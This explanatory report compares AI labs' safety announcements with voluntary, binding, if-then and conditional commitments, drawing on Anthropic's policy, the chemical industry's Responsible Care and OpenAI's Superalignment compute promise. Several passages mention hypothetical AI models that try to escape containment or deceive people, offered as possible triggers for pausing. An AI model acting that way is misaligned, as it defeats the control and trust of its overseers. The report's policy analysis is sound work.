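# Public announcements of safety practices by AI labs, compared with binding commitments and contingency plans

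## Announcements, commitments and contingency plans

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They take many safety measures that no law requires, such as testing new models for dangerous abilities, guarding them against theft and sometimes delaying a release. A lab can keep such a measure private, announce it, bind itself to maintain it, or publish a plan for what it will do if some danger appears. These choices differ in what outsiders can rely on, and people often confuse them.

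Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, a one-man website that scored labs on safety. In his 2024 post "AI companies' commitments", he advised labs that identify a good action to take it, announce that they are doing so and, where relevant, demonstrate it. He argued that announcing good actions lets a lab get credit for them and can draw more attention to them, make the lab more likely to follow through, and help get other labs to do the same.

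He also warned that when labs explain what they plan to do in various situations, as they sometimes should, they should distinguish those plans from binding commitments. Anthropic blurred the two with its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (latest version 2026), which it calls a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of February 2026, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. Many readers had nonetheless taken the policy for a vow to stop development unilaterally under some conditions, and Karnofsky held Anthropic responsible for that impression. The readers had good grounds for it, since Anthropic had referred in its own notes on the 2024 version to its "commitment not to train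 or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

### Six kinds of statement

An announcement is a public statement that a lab is taking or plans to take a safety action, with no set penalty if the lab stops.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that uses the language of obligation but that nobody can enforce. For example, in the text from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, the companies "undertake" to develop their models responsibly, "in accordance with the following voluntary commitments".

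A commitment is binding if someone other than the lab, such as a court, a regulator or the other party to a contract, can impose a consequence for breaking it. This definition excludes bad press, which would otherwise make every public statement binding.

A contingency plan describes what a lab expects to do if a given situation arises, and the lab may revise it. For example, Anthropic's log of policy updates (2026) records that in October 2024 the company published "non-binding descriptions" of the safeguards it was then building for more dangerous models.

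An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure once a stated warning sign or capability appears. Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model can coach a malicious person to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the developer offers it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that coaching, and stores it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do this should neither deploy nor store the model. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about when or whether the capability will arrive can agree on such a rule, because it requires safeguards if the capability appears and little beyond the cost of testing if it never does. Stein-Perlman recommended such commitments for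 much the same reason.

A conditional commitment is a lab's promise to act if it gets assurance that its rivals will act too. Stein-Perlman proposed it for measures that would be good if every frontier lab took them, but burdensome and ineffective if only one did. He also wanted the lab to explain how it could get that assurance.

The terms overlap because "if-then" and "conditional" describe what triggers a commitment, while "voluntary" and "binding" describe what happens if the lab breaks it. An if-then commitment can be either voluntary or binding, and Karnofsky hoped that regulators would eventually enforce some of them. Four tests help classify a statement.

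| Form | Present or future? | Does it depend on a condition? | Can an outsider check it? | What happens on breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Either | Usually not | If the lab shows evidence | No set penalty |
| Voluntary commitment | Future | Sometimes | If the lab shows evidence | Criticism |
| Binding commitment | Future | Sometimes | The enforcer often can; the public may not | A court, regulator or contract partner can act |
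| Contingency plan | Future | Yes, on a situation | Only once the situation arises | The lab may revise the plan |
| If-then commitment | Future | Yes, on a warning sign or capability | If trigger and measure are both specific | Depends on whether it is voluntary or binding |
| Conditional commitment | Future | Yes, on assurance about rivals | Only with knowledge of what rivals do | Depends on whether it is voluntary or binding |

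Deciding whether the condition holds is harder than the table suggests. A direct test of whether a model can coach a novice through making a weapon would require letting novices try to make one. Evaluators use easier tasks instead, as Karnofsky explains in his Carnegie Endowment primer. A model that fails an easy task is probably safe in this respect, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. The lab usually decides, and it has a stake in the answer. Under Anthropic's older policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds would have obliged the company to pause or slow down unilaterally. Karnofsky reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think Anthropic's decisions were unreasonable, though as an employee he is not a neutral judge.

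It is hard to check whether labs keep their commitments, partly because outsiders see only what labs publish. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour, so a company that keeps a promise in private looks much like one that has broken it.

A lab's progress is easier to check when the lab sets a deadline and a measure of success in advance. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one such goal. In February 2026, the company aimed to have an in-house method of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards by 1 January 2027. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic expressed "moderate confidence" in meeting the goal, and in October it announced that it had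 done so, after comparing the method with the bounty programmes it ran between April and September. Anyone could have noticed if the deadline had passed without an announcement, but the claim that the in-house method is at least as good rests on Anthropic's own comparison.

Most of these statements carry no sanction for breach except embarrassment. Anthropic calls its roadmap goals public goals rather than hard commitments, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes Anthropic's remark that falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company. Karnofsky thinks that a public goal has a strong effect inside a company, because staff know that leadership has publicly backed it. He also argues that rigid promises can tie a lab to measures that later turn out to be bad for safety. Both points seem right to me, but the lab still controls the rule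 as well as its own conduct.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month interval ended. Outsiders knew of the lapse only because Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's new policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The change may well have been sensible, but nobody outside the company had a say in it.

### One promise in several forms

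Take the sentence "outside experts test our models before release".

A lab might announce, "Outside experts are testing our new model ahead of its release." A reader can infer only that the lab says this model is being tested now, not that the next one will be. If the lab names the testers, the reader can ask them. If it publishes their findings, it has demonstrated the practice as well as announced it, and the reader can judge the work.

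A voluntary promise might read, "We commit to outside testing of every major model before release." Seven companies made a promise of this type in 2023. *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists "internal and external red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) among the pledges of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. A reader may infer from such a promise that the lab has accepted a standard that critics can quote back to it. But the promise doesn't specify how long the testers get, what access they have or whether a bad result would stop the release, so a lab could keep it by having a consultant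 test each major model for an afternoon.

A contract would settle some of this. The lab might promise a testing organisation four weeks of access to each model before release, and agree to pay damages if it doesn't provide that access. A reader who knows about the contract may infer that the lab would lose money by skipping the test. But the lab and the testing organisation can agree to change the terms, and the public may never see them.

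On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going further by making safety testing a legal duty. As Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models, and regulators could block a release, or even internal training, if they judged the risk unacceptable. The proposal binds no one, including Anthropic. If it became law, regulators could presumably stop a lab that skipped the tests, but they might not use that power.

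The contingency plan reads, "If our own tests suggest that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, we expect to bring in outside experts before we release it." This shows that the lab has thought about the situation and is currently inclined to consult outside experts. If the lab later does something else, it has changed its plan, and the fair response is to ask why.

A lab turns a plan into an if-then commitment when it replaces "we expect to" with "we will not release it until outside experts have tested it". Anthropic has made a related but much weaker commitment, to an outside review of its reasoning rather than an outside test before release. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models. It promises a full review by at least one outside reviewer whenever a report both covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold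 for automating AI research and omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether these conditions hold. The company asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days, but does not promise to hold back a model until the comments arrive.

The last version depends on rivals: "We will give outside experts four weeks with every model before release, provided the other frontier labs do the same." A reader can infer that the lab says it would accept the burden of outside testing if its competitors did too, but not what it will do in the meantime. A lab that allows no outside testing at all can still be fully keeping this promise.

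Anthropic has adopted commitments of this kind on risk in general. One applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably powerful model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall efforts to reduce risk, and will delay its own models until it can do so. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether this condition is met. It does not set out a procedure for competitors to supply the evidence, which is the part Stein-Perlman wanted labs to explain.

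### What no lab had promised in 2024

Stein-Perlman also listed good commitments that no lab had made when he wrote. One was to stop deploying a model once it has demonstrably tried to escape. Another was any concrete commitment on external auditors, such as giving them a role in assessing risk before deployment. He also wanted labs to promise never to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise the company, or otherwise discourage anyone from publishing concerns, except to protect trade secrets and dangerous information.

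By July 2026 Anthropic had written partial versions of two of these into its policy. It promised the outside reviews of Risk Reports and a third-party check, about once a year, on whether it had followed its own procedures. It also promised to protect staff from retaliation when they report breaches of the policy, and to keep non-disparagement clauses from stopping people from raising safety concerns. The promise about non-disparagement clauses is narrower than what Stein-Perlman asked for, since Anthropic may still use them for other purposes. All of these promises are voluntary in the sense above, because Anthropic's board can approve a change to the policy.

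The policy does not require Anthropic to take a model out of service after an escape attempt. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause to make its models safer, even in cases its stated commitments do not cover.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that labs make up for such missing triggers by acting as if they had written if-then commitments some years ago, and taking whatever measures they would have promised then. One example in the essay is an imagined list from 2020 that includes pausing AI development if an AI seems to deceive people or breaks out of containment in a toy example. This approach guards against the risk that people stop finding a behaviour alarming once they are used to it. But no lab made those promises, so people could reasonably disagree about what a lab would have signed in 2020, and none of them could hold the lab to their version.

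### Four questions for each case

Stein-Perlman stated his four reasons for announcing in a single sentence and offered no evidence for them. They are claims about what happens after a lab speaks, so the way to test them is to look at labs that did, and to ask the same things each time:

1. What exactly did the lab say?
2. Did it do what it said, and how can outsiders tell?
3. Who gave it credit or blame?
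4. Did rivals copy it?

When one AI lab makes a safety announcement after a rival does, the order alone cannot show whether the first announcement caused the second. Both labs may have been responding to the same incident or the same government.

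## Reasons for and against announcing safety work

In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies commitments*, Stein-Perlman claimed four benefits for announcing safety work: attention, follow-through, credit and imitation. All four depend on how the public, the lab's own staff or its rivals react. Researchers have studied such reactions in theory and in other industries, and their work suggests when an announcement should matter.

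### Attention

People can praise, demand or copy a safety measure only if they know about it. When a lab announces one, journalists, legislators and engineers at other labs learn that the measure exists and that at least one company considers it practical.

With a public statement, each lab also knows that the other labs have heard it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that this sort of common knowledge can be critical for starting cooperation. Companies that share a worry may fail to act on it together because each thinks the others don't care. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time.

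The main objection is that people notice that a lab has a safety plan but don't examine it. Stein-Perlman complained in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* that almost nobody paid attention to the contents of the safety plans from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, or to whether the companies followed them. He thought public discussion went little further than noting that these three companies had plans and others did not. If he is right, an empty plan attracts as much attention as a thorough one, so labs have little reason to write a thorough one.

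It may be enough, though, for a few people to read a lab's safety documents closely and for everyone else to use their conclusions. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric, and a journalist can quote a score without reading the documents behind it. This works only if the lab publishes enough for a specialist to grade.

### Follow-through

Karnofsky wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that people at a company who want to deploy an unsafe system could find it hard to do so once the company has committed not to. Colleagues who object can point to the published commitment instead of arguing the case from scratch.

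A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, who claimed a fair amount of experience with voluntary commitments in other industries, gave several reasons why it is hard for a company to back out of one. A company that does so looks hypocritical to the public, regulators and its own employees. If it used the practice to promote a product, it may face a claim of deceptive advertising, and a publicly traded company may face a claim that it misled shareholders. Large organisations also find it much easier to create teams and procedures than to get rid of them, which helps keep a practice going even without outside scrutiny.

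One of Karnofsky's own examples counts against these arguments. He cited Google's 2018 statement that it would not design or deploy AI in weapons as an example of self-regulation. According to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025), Google gave up AI for weapons and surveillance after employees protested against a military project called Maven. In 2021 it took on Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, and employees who protested lost their jobs. In early 2025 it removed the pledge, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford concludes that companies can withdraw from voluntary commitments for any reason with minimal immediate repercussions.

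Still, Google's pledge on weapons work stayed in place for about seven years, and when Google dropped it, outsiders could see that the company's position had changed. Nobody outside the company can say how much weapons work it turned down because of the pledge. At most, a lab's announcement makes it harder for the lab to stop a practice, and not much harder if few people would object.

Karnofsky's worry about rigid promises applies to announcements too, because a lab that keeps up a good practice to avoid embarrassment will also keep up an obsolete one. Wildeford allows that Google's change of course may have been justified, and if so, it was useful that the company could make it. A lab keeps the most flexibility when it describes only what it does now, but then nobody has grounds to complain if it stops.

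### Credit

Customers, investors, regulators and job applicants may all prefer a careful lab, but they can rarely see how careful a lab is. Askell and colleagues point out that buyers who cannot assess the risk of an AI system cannot adjust what they are willing to pay for it. An announcement gives these groups some information to judge by. If they respond with business or trust, the lab recovers some of what it spent on safety.

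A careless lab can publish the same safety announcement as a careful one. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if it is as easy to make when false as when true, and such a statement provides little evidence by itself. This makes it easy for labs to engage in safetywashing, or presenting work as safety progress when it does little to reduce risk.

A simple calculation shows when a lab would gain by bluffing. Suppose that the credit for a safety claim is worth 5 to a lab, in whatever units it cares about. If the claim is false, outsiders catch the lab with probability *p*, and being caught costs it *F*, which includes losing the credit. The lab's expected gain from a false claim is then

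5 − *pF*,

so bluffing fails to pay only when *pF* is greater than 5. If outsiders have a one in ten chance of catching the lab, *F* must exceed 50, which is ten times what the lab gains by lying. If they have an even chance, *F* need only exceed 10.

Verification can therefore partly replace punishment. Raising the chance of detection from 0.1 to 0.5 deters bluffing as much as multiplying the penalty by five. This matters for AI because bad press is usually a small penalty, and outsiders may find it easier to gain more access than to impose a larger one. But even if detection is certain, the penalty *F* must exceed 5 to deter bluffing, so a lab whose customers don't care that it lied will go on lying.

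A lab can also show that it is careful by taking on an upfront cost that would be too high for a less careful lab. This is called a costly signal. Suppose that letting outside experts test a model for a month costs a careful lab 2, because they find little to fix, and costs a careless lab 8, because they find faults that delay the release. If the credit is still worth 5, the careful lab gains 3 and the careless lab loses 3, so only the careful lab has reason to invite the testers. The signal works because testing costs the careless lab more. A gift of 8 to a university would cost both labs the same, so it would show only that they had the money.

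The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, has applied this idea to governments. CSET describes a credible signal as a pledge whose maker would suffer political, reputational or financial harm by backing down. In the calculation above, this means a large *F*. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* cautions that such signals can conflict with privacy and security and sometimes confuse their audience.

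Raising *p* or *F* does not stop a lab from making claims that are true but unimportant. A lab that announces 10,000 safety tests may have run them all but chosen easy ones, and nobody could catch it in a lie because the claim would be true. The remedy is for the lab to publish the tests or show them to someone competent to judge whether they were weak. This is a good reason to take seriously Stein-Perlman's advice that labs should demonstrate what they do as well as announce it.

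### Imitation

Askell and colleagues wanted to explain why companies that would all prefer to develop AI safely might still skimp on safety. If the first company to market earns the most, each has a reason to save time by testing less, and once one does, the others feel pressure to follow. Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledge that this may be false, since companies that enter a market later often do better. They say a company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, even if it competes on everything else.

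To illustrate the argument with numbers, suppose two labs, A and B, are each deciding whether to adopt a safety measure, such as a month of outside testing before every release. The first number in each cell is what Lab A gets, and the second is what Lab B gets.

| | Lab B adopts | Lab B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A adopts** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Lab A does not** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both labs do best if both adopt. A lab that adopts alone does worst, because it bears the delay while its rival gets ahead. Let *q* be the chance, in Lab A's eyes, that Lab B will adopt. Then Lab A expects

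4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q* if it adopts, and

3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q* if it does not.

Adopting has the higher expected payoff when *q* is greater than one half. A lab that estimates *q* at 0.4 expects 2.2 from adopting and 2.4 from holding out, so it holds out. If its rival's announcement raises that estimate to 0.6, it expects 2.8 from adopting and 2.6 from holding out, so it adopts. An announcement can therefore change what a lab does without changing the payoff of any outcome. This kind of game is called a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare each if they hunt alone.

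Suppose instead that a lab that holds out while its rival adopts gets 5 rather than 3, perhaps because a month's lead wins it most of the customers. Holding out is then worth 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 3*q*, which is always 1 more than adopting. Lab A does better by holding out even if it is certain that Lab B will adopt, and the same is true of Lab B. Both hold out and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by adopting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and no announcement gets them out of it, because being more confident that the other will adopt gives neither lab a reason to adopt.

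An enforceable joint promise would solve this problem. If both labs sign a contract under which a lab that doesn't adopt pays a penalty of more than 1, each lab does better by adopting, whatever the other does. Any other penalty or reward worth more than 1, such as a legal fine for holdouts or public credit for adopters, has the same effect.

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in the first game. The examples in this table come from *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), the summary OpenAI published alongside the paper.

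| Factor | What changes in the game | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *q* rises | A company publicly commits to a high safety standard, or shows what it spends on safety |
| Shared upside | The 4 for joint adoption rises | Companies see that good norms, set early, prevent failures and misuse |
| Low exposure | The 1 for adopting alone rises | The EU bars electronics with lead solder, so a firm that complies loses little to one that doesn't |
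| Low advantage | The 3 for holding out alone falls | A firm that ignores the USB standard makes plugs that fit hardly anything |
| Shared downside | The 2 for joint inaction falls | After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear companies expected the whole industry to suffer from another |

Changes in the payoffs make announcements more effective because they lower the confidence a lab needs to adopt. If joint adoption is worth 5 instead of 4, or holding out alone is worth 2 instead of 3, adopting is the better choice once *q* exceeds one third. But an announcement alone affects only trust, and doesn't change the other four rows unless it also earns the lab some credit.

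It is also not obvious that a statement of intent should affect trust. In the stag hunt, a lab that plans to hold out gets 3 if its rival adopts and 2 if it doesn't, so even that lab wants its rival to believe it will adopt. A statement of intent is therefore cheap talk here as well. A lab does better to adopt the measure, show that it has done so, and then announce it. Its rival then knows that it will get 4 for adopting and 3 for holding out. A lab that expects its rival to choose the higher payoff can go first with some confidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival would get 4 for adopting and 5 for holding out, so it would hold out and leave the first lab with 1.

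Labs release many models, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Suppose that the labs play the prisoner's dilemma with every release, and that each will drop the measure for good if the other does. A lab that drops the measure gains 1 now, by getting 5 instead of 4, and loses 2 in every later round. On average, it loses more than it gains as long as the chance of another round is always more than one third. Askell and colleagues note for similar reasons that repeated problems are generally easier to solve than one-off ones, but warn that very rapid progress in AI might make the situation more like a one-off. Cooperation here also depends on each lab threatening to drop a safety measure, and the public would be worse off if a lab ever carried out that threat.

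If one company shows more trust in another, the second has reason to respond in kind, and a loss of trust can spread in the same way. Askell and colleagues recommend some forgiveness, because a company may misread a rival's actions, or the rival may have made an honest mistake. They acknowledge that their model leaves out most of this, since it treats cooperation as all or nothing and assumes that each company understands perfectly what the other is doing.

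The main question is whether a lab gains more by skipping a measure that its rival adopts than it does when both adopt it. Askell and colleagues say that close competition makes cooperation harder, because a small saving in time can then change who is ahead. The answer presumably also varies by measure. Publishing test results is a small burden for a lab, while holding back a finished model for months could be a large one. If this account of labs' incentives is roughly right, rivals should copy the less burdensome measures more readily after an announcement.

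Experience in other industries suggests that even cheap measures don't always spread. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes a voluntary project by the chemical company Dow and an environmental group that cut toxic emissions by 37 percent and saved Dow $5.6 million a year. The group then invited 65 other firms to join similar projects, and none accepted. Perhaps the savings were peculiar to Dow, or perhaps the other firms' managers had other priorities. Signing up to a safety programme is much easier than changing how a factory runs, and one such programme did spread. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of Responsible Care, and that other industries, including electricity, had based programmes on it.

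### What happened in the chemical industry

Responsible Care, a programme the US chemical industry launched in 1989, is a useful comparison for AI because it was public, voluntary and largely self-assessed, and because researchers have measured its effects. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. People who did not live near a plant made little distinction between chemical companies, so no company could repair its reputation alone.

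The industry's trade association made the programme a condition of membership. Members signed up to ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified the practices a firm should have in place but not the results it should achieve. For example, they called for ongoing waste reduction but let each firm decide how much. Every year the firms graded their own progress. One board member described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in theory expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

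King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report their emissions of toxic chemicals. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 of these firms as members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the rest served as the comparison group. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level they would expect that year from a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry.

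Members of Responsible Care tended to be larger and better known than other firms, and polluted more for their size and sector. After the programme began, they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they advise caution about saying that Responsible Care did harm. They are more confident that it did not make its members improve faster.

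They suggest that the programme may have worked as a "smoke screen". Without a common code, firms would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. A common code makes firms look alike, so a poor performer can join for protection and make little effort, as long as outsiders cannot judge its performance for themselves. This is industry-wide safetywashing, but the members need not have been lying, since they had adopted the codes and the codes did not require them to cut pollution by any particular amount.

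The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Its rate of improvement rose after 1990, but the acceleration came from firms outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have focused outsiders' attention on the firms that had not joined, in which case the announcement put pressure on firms that had not made it.

Later research makes the programme look better on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. Because firms choose whether to join, simply comparing members with non-members could mislead. To isolate the effect of membership, the study used regulatory pressure over pollution, which affects whether a firm joins but should not directly affect how many accidents its plants have. It estimated that membership prevented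 about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave an estimate of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as large. Both estimates suggest that membership reduced accidents, but they differ so much that the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

A programme might reduce accidents but not pollution because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while the neighbours suffer much of the harm from emissions. King and Lenox had suggested that programmes like this can spread good practice when it also benefits the firm that adopts it. If the same holds for AI, labs would probably learn more readily from one another how to protect a model from theft than how to avoid harms to the public.

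Responsible Care also improved the industry's reputation, which benefited everybody. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King examined other chemical firms' share prices in the five days after an accident. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care it cost them about 1.1 percent, and after that the effect was negligible. They also checked whether investors had simply forgotten Bhopal, and found no significant sign of gradual fading.

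The improvement came because accidents at member firms now did less damage to the rest of the industry. But members were no better protected than non-members, even though only members had paid for the programme. This weakens the claim that announcing safety work earns a lab credit. If the public sees AI labs as one industry, a careful lab's announcements may improve the reputation of careless ones too. The careful lab can expect credit of its own only if people can tell it apart from its rivals, which again requires evidence that somebody can check.

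The nuclear power industry did better, by most accounts, with its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox attribute this partly to the institute's small number of members and to government regulation that limited competition between them. A federal regulator also backed the institute. The institute twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who can find out what a firm is doing and have no stake in protecting it. King later observed in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance.

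The chemical industry moved towards outside verification. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005, members had to obtain certification from an outside body. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members with non-members at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect of certification on accidents.

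That result limits the argument that verification can substitute for punishment, although certification may have had a real effect too small for the data to reveal. The *p* in the calculation is the chance that a checker catches the failure that matters. An auditor who confirms that a company has a safety management system may be very likely to catch a missing document but unlikely to catch a dangerous plant.

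Researchers could study Responsible Care because the law required factories to report their emissions, whether or not they had joined the program. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. This is still largely true of AI, which has no long public record of how dangerous each lab's models are or how well each lab guards them.

### Further costs of announcing

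Announcements may take the place of regulation. Governments are less likely to pass laws when an industry appears to be dealing with a problem itself, and companies know this. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes in industries that citizens and governments distrust. Nick Basta, in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, mentions the view that the chemical industry started Responsible Care to head off "an avalanche of regulation", although he thinks its later development, with mandatory compliance and auditing, was remarkable. The share-price results give some reason for concern, because investors stopped treating an accident at one firm as bad news for the others even though the programme had not made its members cut pollution any faster than other firms.

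Wildeford replies that voluntary practices often lead to law. Airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and those practices later became the basis of federal rules. Legislators can see from such practices which requirements are workable. Judges deciding whether a company was negligent will also often look at what similar companies do. Once most labs test for a danger, a lab that doesn't will find it harder to claim that it took reasonable care.

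Both effects could be real. Wildeford himself doubts that the usual path from voluntary practice to regulation is fast enough for AI, and notes that it depends on surviving the early failures. An announcement seems most likely to help legislators if it describes a practice in enough detail for them to write it into a rule, and most likely to hinder them if it merely reassures people.

Announcing safety practices in detail can be dangerous because some of the information is sensitive. A full description of how a lab stops its model from helping with weapons would also help people get round those safeguards. Askell and colleagues say developers may rightly withhold things such as private data, code tied to a company's own infrastructure and systems that are easy to misuse. They consider full transparency neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. A lab can instead announce the practice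 in general terms, explain how it makes its decisions and show the rest to an outside assessor. The public then has to trust the assessor, but the assessor has less to gain than the lab from a favourable assessment.

The lab that discloses the most may also get the most blame. When Anthropic reported its three-day lapse in 2024, it exposed itself to criticism that a rival with a worse record could have avoided by saying nothing. In the earlier calculation, an open lab raises its own *p* but not its rivals'. King and Lenox found that their own results might have a similar problem, because members of Responsible Care may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms did, and so have looked dirtier than they were.

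If critics respond only to what labs admit, each lab will learn to admit less. Critics can reduce this problem by asking every lab the same questions and counting a missing answer as a failure, roughly as Wang and colleagues did. A lab then gains nothing by withholding an answer.

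## OpenAI's promises on safety computing power and non-disparagement

Within a year, OpenAI made two public promises about safety, with very different results. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling future AI systems. Ten months later a leader of that research quit, complaining that his team had struggled to get enough. In May 2024 OpenAI promised to free former employees from contracts that forbade them to criticise it, and it sent out releases the same day. The second promise may have fared better because former employees could see whether a release had arrived, while nobody outside OpenAI can see how it uses its chips, although the second promise also took far fewer resources to keep.

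### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, to find ways to make AI systems that are much smarter than people follow human intentions. OpenAI hoped to solve the core technical problems within four years. The opening lines promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", and a later passage added that this would be "over the next four years".

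These words don't settle how much computing power the researchers would get in any given year. A person familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that there was never a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. Suppose that the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The readings that Kahn's source described would then give the research roughly these amounts:

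| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

Under the most generous reading, OpenAI promised four times as much computing power as under either of the other two, and under the last reading it could provide very little before July 2026.

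Many people also missed the words "secured to date", which limit the promise to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Shapira wrote in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* that the company would dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to the team, without mentioning a date. The gap between a fifth of the 2023 total and a fifth of the current total widened as OpenAI grew. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, about a 17-fold increase overall. If "secured" meant the chips OpenAI was using in 2023, a fifth of them amounted to little more than 1 percent of its capacity by the end of 2025. The share would be larger if OpenAI also counted chips it had ordered but not yet received.

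The announcement drew attention, which was the first benefit Stein-Perlman claimed for announcing. The press repeated the figure, and AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted Leike's remark that "20% of compute is not a small amount". OpenAI also advertised for researchers in the same post, and the large figure presumably helped with recruiting. Some of the attention was unfriendly, as when Shapira responded to the announcement by arguing that OpenAI should pause.

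In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would merge it into the company's other research. By August, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left.

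Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the computing power it was promised. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budget meetings. The company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned days later. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

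A more specific figure came out in April 2026, when Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker report that the team had received only around 1 or 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. This is hard to reconcile with the first two rows of the table and suggests a clear breach. Under the last row, however, OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver, so nobody can yet say that it has broken its promise.

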